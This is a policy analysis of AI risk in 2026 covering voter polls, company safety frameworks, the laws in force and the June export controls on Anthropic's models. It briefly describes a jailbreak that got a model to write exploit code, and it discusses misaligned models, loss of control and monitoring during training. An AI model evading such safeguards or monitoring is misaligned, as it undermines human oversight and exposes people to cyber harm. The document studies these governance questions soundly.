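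Attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Polls taken around the midterm elections put AI higher than the Yale poll had. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues.

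The 24%, 35% and 44% figures come from three different questions put to different groups of people, so they don't necessarily show a steep climb. The two October figures differ by nine points, almost as much as the apparent rise since spring. Rankings also depend on what else is on the list. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that a September poll by Emerson placed AI regulation immediately after immigration and gasoline prices. Salience may well have risen after September, but none of these polls can establish that. Gallup's monthly question would be a better test, because its wording stays the same and its baseline is close to zero.

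Even by the highest October figure, AI was far behind the economy, which 84% of voters in Pew's survey called very important. But it was almost level with abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%), which have influenced many votes in the past. Voters could call any number of issues very important, so the result does not show what they would give up for any of them. Democratic voters were much more likely than Republican voters to rate AI as very important (54% to 34%).

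### Which worries do safety programmes address?

Jobs are the most consistent worry, and developers' safety measures, such as evaluations for biological weapons and filters on cyberattacks, do little to protect them. Alignment may even put jobs at greater risk, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better replacement for an employee. People are more pessimistic about the labour market than about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. That share was 24% in 2023 and 21% in 2025.

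Energy is another worry that a safety team can't do much about. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. EconoTimes reported that opposition had reached 72% by late September. This is one of the few measures taken both before and after the September surge, but the rise could just as easily reflect higher electricity bills as fear of the models. Developers can respond by paying for power lines or building elsewhere, neither of which would count as AI safety.

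Safety programmes do more about fraud and deception, but their reach is limited. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025 found that 77% worried about rivals of the United States using AI to cause political chaos, for instance with faked videos. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI* reports that fewer worried about permanent job losses (71%) or electricity demand (61%). A developer can block its own model from making a fake video of a politician, but it can't stop somebody from making one with a model whose weights are public.

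Ordinary safeguards can likewise address only some of the worry about children. A company can limit what its chatbot discusses with a teenager, but it has much less control over whether pupils still learn to write essays. Quinnipiac found that 64% of adults expect AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier, and better filters would probably change few of their minds.

Developers' safety programmes concentrate on catastrophe, and the public worries about it when pollsters ask. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said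 the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation.

These worries overlap. In the CBS survey, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. Their answers about rogue machines may therefore partly reflect a general dislike of AI, and a developer might reduce that danger without making its critics any happier. A company could also win public goodwill by subsidising electricity bills and promising to retrain workers while doing nothing about the risk of losing control of its models.

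### How public worry could reach a company

The evidence so far suggests that customers are not turning away from AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's polls, and the share volunteering that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Roughly a quarter of adults now use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Trust did not rise with use, as about three quarters of adults in both Quinnipiac polls said they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever.

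Public worry could still affect individual companies without changing total use. A worried customer might switch to a chatbot with a better reputation for safety, which would still count as AI use. Many people also use whatever tool their employer has bought, so their worries matter less than those of the manager who signed the contract.

Public concern could plausibly affect companies through recruitment, but opinion polls provide little direct evidence that it does. Young adults are an important source of new staff, and their concern has risen the most, so developers could find hiring harder. But the people who apply to AI companies are not typical of everyone under 30, and polls about concern do not measure whether anyone has turned down a job. Resignations over safety are also weak evidence of public pressure, since people who leave may be reacting to what they saw inside the company.

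Legislators have more reason to respond to public worry. According to EconoTimes, 86% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development. Demand for rules extends well beyond AI's opponents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, as did 43% of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive.

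This pressure is weaker because AI is a low priority for voters. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A politician who believes this can safely vote against a popular AI bill. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI to defend, either. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 23% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

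The industry also lobbies heavily. The Counterfactual puts its federal lobbying at $105 million in 2025, compared with $310,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group. Comparing a whole industry with one group exaggerates the gap, but the gap is probably still very large. Some legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI anyway, though that alone does not show that voters' worry was the cause.

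Data centres are the exception, because they give people with a general worry about AI something local to oppose. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Pew found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8% like them. Even among Republican voters the split was 44% to 14%. Politicians may take this as a warning, though voters who dislike a position don't necessarily vote on it. In a Gallup survey of 1,057 registered voters in October, 30% called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, barely more than the 29% for climate change, which came last of 11 issues, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

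Investors might care about local opposition sooner than about extinction, because a blocked building site can delay computing capacity that a developer needs to serve its customers. It is much less clear whether investors have acted on public worry. Pointer reports that OpenAI cancelled a model release over safety concerns and postponed its share offering, but gives no sign that public opinion caused either decision.

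Donors affect companies less directly, by paying for outside research and advocacy. Giving money is a stronger sign of concern than answering a poll, but by the summer of 2026 few new donors had given much, even though AI had become more prominent over the previous few years. According to the July edition of the funder bulletin, the big AI safety funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. That edition came out two months before attention to AI risk surged, so it cannot show whether the surge brought in new donors.

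## What do companies' own rules require before a release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. Under these frameworks, a developer tests powerful new models for a short list of dangers and, if a model crosses a threshold, puts safeguards in place before selling it. The developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Since the start of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to more testing, monitoring and disclosure, but they have weakened their promises to stop.

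### How an if-then rule works

A safety framework is a set of rules that require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. To write such a rule, the developer first names a danger and works out how a model could bring it about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

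The developer then sets a capability threshold and designs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's biology evaluations cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests first and can add slower work, such as laboratory studies, if it wants more evidence. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer chooses safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

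If a model's measured capability is at or above a set threshold, the developer may release it only if the risk that remains with safeguards in place is no more than the developer will accept. A developer can therefore loosen this rule by raising the threshold, changing how it measures capability, or accepting more risk.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a number for *r*\*. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic's recommendations to the industry call for "a strong argument" that a catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI mostly leaves out how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That reading is fair, but nobody can yet calculate the chance that a chatbot helps cause an epidemic, so a precise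 limit could seem more rigorous than it is.

### Help with biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights.

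A model crosses the higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that wants to build a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both. For new weapons, it recommends protections that would probably mean the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels. Its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, along with policy advice for governments. Anthropic could therefore release a model that crosses the threshold for new weapons and keep every promise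 in its plan without meeting its own recommendations for the industry.

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong security and safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. As its models approached the High level in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing.

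A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering for a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current biology rules. OpenAI also compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline, which is stricter than it may look, because a model can still meet the threshold even if rival chatbots already offer the same help.

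Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the first level for weapons of mass destruction covers models that give people with low or moderate resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Before a general release, an internal governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on a forecast of harm, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold depends more on the user's skill.

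### Who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their procedures in enough detail to compare them.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Mostly its own experts | Mostly its own staff, with outside testers for some models |
| Judge the result | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Oversee the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the risk report | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
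| Change the rules | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate, after the group's recommendation |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who can appoint members of Anthropic's board and demand an outside review of a risk report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' systems already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust have to approve. This is a useful protection, because almost any company in a race could make that argument.

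OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited power. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leaders also have the final say on changes to the company's safety framework, subject to the board, while Anthropic's executives need the board's approval to change theirs.

Staffing matters as much as formal powers, because a company's promise to evaluate a model means much less if it can cut the staff who do the evaluations without breaking that promise. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes.

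### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's April 2025 framework added protections against misaligned models, which might cause harm without any malicious user, and made AI self-improvement a separate category. It dropped political persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its usage rules, and demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

Before this revision, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. It now allows the release of models rated High if they have adequate safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds because OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards on, so a very capable model could still count as medium. It now measures capability without safeguards and judges the safeguards separately. This method is more sensible, but outsiders can no longer compare a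 published score with a simple limit.

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

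Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards worth 8 on a ten-point scale, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3. OpenAI could then go down to 4 if it judged that this added little to the danger the rival had already created. There is some logic to this, since strict filters on one model do less good when anyone can use another. But the least careful competitor then determines how low the requirement can go. Another company could use the same clause to go down to 4 too, leaving three poorly protected models where there might have been one.

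OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level was first tested in 2026, over hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, after finding that its Astra model might have reached Critical (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

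In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, described the safeguards such a model needed and judged that Astra had them. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. A halt to "further development" would seem to rule out this smaller-scale work too, unless OpenAI had already settled its Critical standard internally.

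OpenAI also made expensive additions to its rules. It now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. These rules apply earlier than a release rule would, and they address a danger the company had underestimated.

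### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The promise remained through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

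Anthropic had already changed some of the requirements behind that promise. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level one level in advance. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal a model. That explanation is plausible, but the change came eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model, which would also be consistent with a company finding that it couldn't meet the old standard.

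Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. It therefore dropped its commitment to reduce risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do.

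Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay if a competitor is close behind with weak protections, which is the situation the rewrite was meant to address.

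"Highly capable" also applies only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help design a new biological weapon would not qualify on that basis alone. Anthropic would still have to provide the protections in its plan, and it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic 2026, change log), though any company has that freedom without a policy.

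The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection is stronger than the claim that Anthropic's reasoning is wrong, since a lone pause may well achieve little. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and people who joined or supported the company because of an unconditional promise did not get what they were offered.

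In 2026, Anthropic also began requiring itself to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Later revisions gave the Trust its power to demand outside reviews and reduced the number of employees guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

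### Outside checks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including their safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

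| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach danger thresholds. It recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. According to the index, it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind other than the top executives can halt a deployment. The grades predate OpenAI's new monitoring rules and the latest version of Anthropic's policy.

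The institute's and its panel's views on AI risk affect the scoring. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers add their own controls.

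The ranking is more reliable than the grades, at least among companies that sell similar products in similar ways. A more lenient panel would probably have given every company higher marks and still placed Anthropic above xAI. The finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the panel's opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies.

An index based mostly on published documents can't establish whether a company ran its tests properly. Evaluators working inside the company are more likely to find out. In October 2026 Anthropic gave access to staff from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Evaluators with such access can ask why a test was dropped or look at a result before it is written up. But such access doesn't let them stop a release, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.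 METR also helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, so it is better placed to judge whether Anthropic follows its policy than whether such policies are a good idea.

Anthropic has set sensible standards for formal outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. An outside party also reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

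### Lobbying or learning?

Some critics see safety frameworks as a form of corporate lobbying, because legislators who know little about AI look for existing rules to copy and the companies have already written some. GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that sets itself lenient rules may therefore face a lenient law later, and until then it can argue that its own rules make a law unnecessary. The Future of Life Institute adds that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI talk about safety more reassuringly than their positions on legislation justify.

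Holden Karnofsky has made the best-known case for starting with imperfect rules. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal stake in the matter. He argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules for dangerous AI, but that waiting for a mature science could take too long. Companies can try a rule, find its faults and fix them much faster than a legislature can, and governments can then adopt what works. If-then rules also let people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does.

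Both sides expect company rules to shape the law, and they disagree mainly about why companies revise them. Anthropic's experience in 2024 fits either view. The company found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the short deadline had forced its teams to rush, which is a good reason to change it, but the company was also relaxing a rule it had just broken.

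The evidence of learning is better for the biology safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Although Anthropic judged its own success, the goal was specific, difficult and directly related to the danger.

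Karnofsky's argument is strongest for technical rules like these, where companies learn from experience which tests and filters work. It is weaker for a promise to pause. Such a promise is valuable because the company is bound by it even when stopping would be expensive and rivals are close, so revising it as that situation approaches removes most of its value.

### Is "condition" the right word?

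A developer with its own safety framework must meet the framework's conditions, but it can also waive or change them. The framework can still restrain the developer if changing it is slow, public or embarrassing. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy and must publish each new version with a list of changes. But it may publish on the day the new version takes effect, so it could change a threshold and release a model under the new one that same day. A notice period of a few months, or a rule that changes apply only to future models, would make the policy much more binding.

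The safeguards against known biological weapons can reasonably be called conditions for release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both specified them and put them in place, and a release without them would be an obvious breach. The companies' promises to stop are closer to statements of intent, because Anthropic has withdrawn its promise for the case where stopping would hurt the company most, and OpenAI decides for itself when a halt can end.

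The law can make part of a company's framework binding, because the company cannot amend a statute. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026 and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. OpenAI can drop those extra practices whenever it wants. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". A company's own framework is evidence that it is willing to hold a model back, but not that it is required to.

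## Does the law require safety work before a release?

As of December 2026, European, Californian and Chinese laws all require some safety work from AI developers. Of the three, only China requires a company to pass a regulator's review before it launches a chatbot, and that review mostly covers political and illegal content. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but its government used export controls to force two of them off the market in June 2026.

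### Four legal duties

A law can require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, to report incidents, to reduce risk to an acceptable level, or to obtain approval before release. Suppose tests show that a new model would significantly help someone design a virus. If the law only requires the company to follow its published policy, the company must do what it promised there, which may be very little. A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong. A duty to reduce risk requires the company to add safeguards, or to hold the model back if they aren't good enough. But the company judges this itself, and a regulator who disagrees can only act afterwards. Only an approval rule keeps the model off the market until someone outside the company approves its release.

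Some governments can also order a company to withdraw a model that is already on sale. This power is weaker than an approval rule because a slow regulator leaves the model on sale instead of delaying its release.

### The main statutes

| Law | Covers | Most demanding duty | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 training operations | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
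| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply to developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Public services able to influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register before launch | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | August 2023 |

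The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

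Of the three Western laws, the European one imposes the strictest duties. A developer above the threshold must evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any "systemic" risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model around its release. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The Commission can later order a company to restrict or recall a model, but it has had the power to fine developers of these models for only four months.

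SB 53 gives legal force to the kind of safety framework that developers already publish. A large developer must follow its own framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the company still writes the framework, and if it loosens a threshold, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

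The framework that the law applies to may also differ from the one people know. The blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise in the better-known policy therefore doesn't automatically violate California law.

An early dispute over SB 53 was about how to read a company's own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity, but replied that the protections were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. A regulator enforcing a company's promises will often face arguments like this, and the company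 can prevent the next one by rewriting the disputed wording in its favor.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

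China does require clearance before a public launch. The developer tests its service against a national standard and registers with the internet regulator, which can refuse. Under the standard, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. In the first stage of a 2025 enforcement campaign, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, and the campaign's targets included services that had not registered. But the standard mainly covers subversion, discrimination, privacy and similar problems with what a chatbot writes, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in the ways that Western safety frameworks try to measure. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

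### The June 2026 restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which was less restricted. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the plan several times and nobody had objected. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to report a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success.

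At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

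Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

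Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, partly supported its view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions software defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the company had dismissed the report as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. It is quite possible that the jailbreak was minor and that Anthropic called it minor too quickly.

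On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

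Someone familiar with the June order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Formally, an executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

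This approval process had no published safety standard and no deadline for decisions. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch, but that did not protect the company when officials acted three days later. If officials can act this way, a developer has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them, which may or may not make its models safer. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

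### Proposals for a formal power to block

Anthropic's objection was to the procedure. The same month, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases. He had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers to regulate, and disclosure would help people find out. He thought disclosure was no longer enough now that models could threaten banks and power grids.

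He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release, with protections against political favouritism.

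The comparison with aviation makes the proposal sound a little stricter than it is. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the regulator has certified the design. Amodei would make testing compulsory and give the government a veto, but he does not clearly say that a model would need approval before release. Aviation regulators also have better measurements. They expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate this from tests of parts and decades of accident records. Without a comparable number, an AI regulator would have to rely much more on judgement, so its independence would matter a great deal.

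In November Amodei went further, proposing five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. It would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

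The added power over internal use is important because a rule that covered only sales would have applied too late to address any danger inside Anthropic while its staff were using Mythos Preview.

Under the speed limit Amodei suggested, a much more capable model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, so it has tried only a mild version of what it recommends. The shorter wait fits Amodei's argument that companies need a common rule.

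Zvi supports much of the plan but doubts that its testing rules would constrain developers. The major developers already test their models before release, so a law that requires testing changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Zvi also thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. These are good objections to the first principle, and because of them, the most important part of the second is the government's power to block a release.

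Congress has considered a similar power. In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

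The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which could leave the public with less protection if the federal rules were weak. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, raised the same issue. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations, and its original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of the Act's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would keep more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and thinks obeying it should not shield companies from liability for harm.

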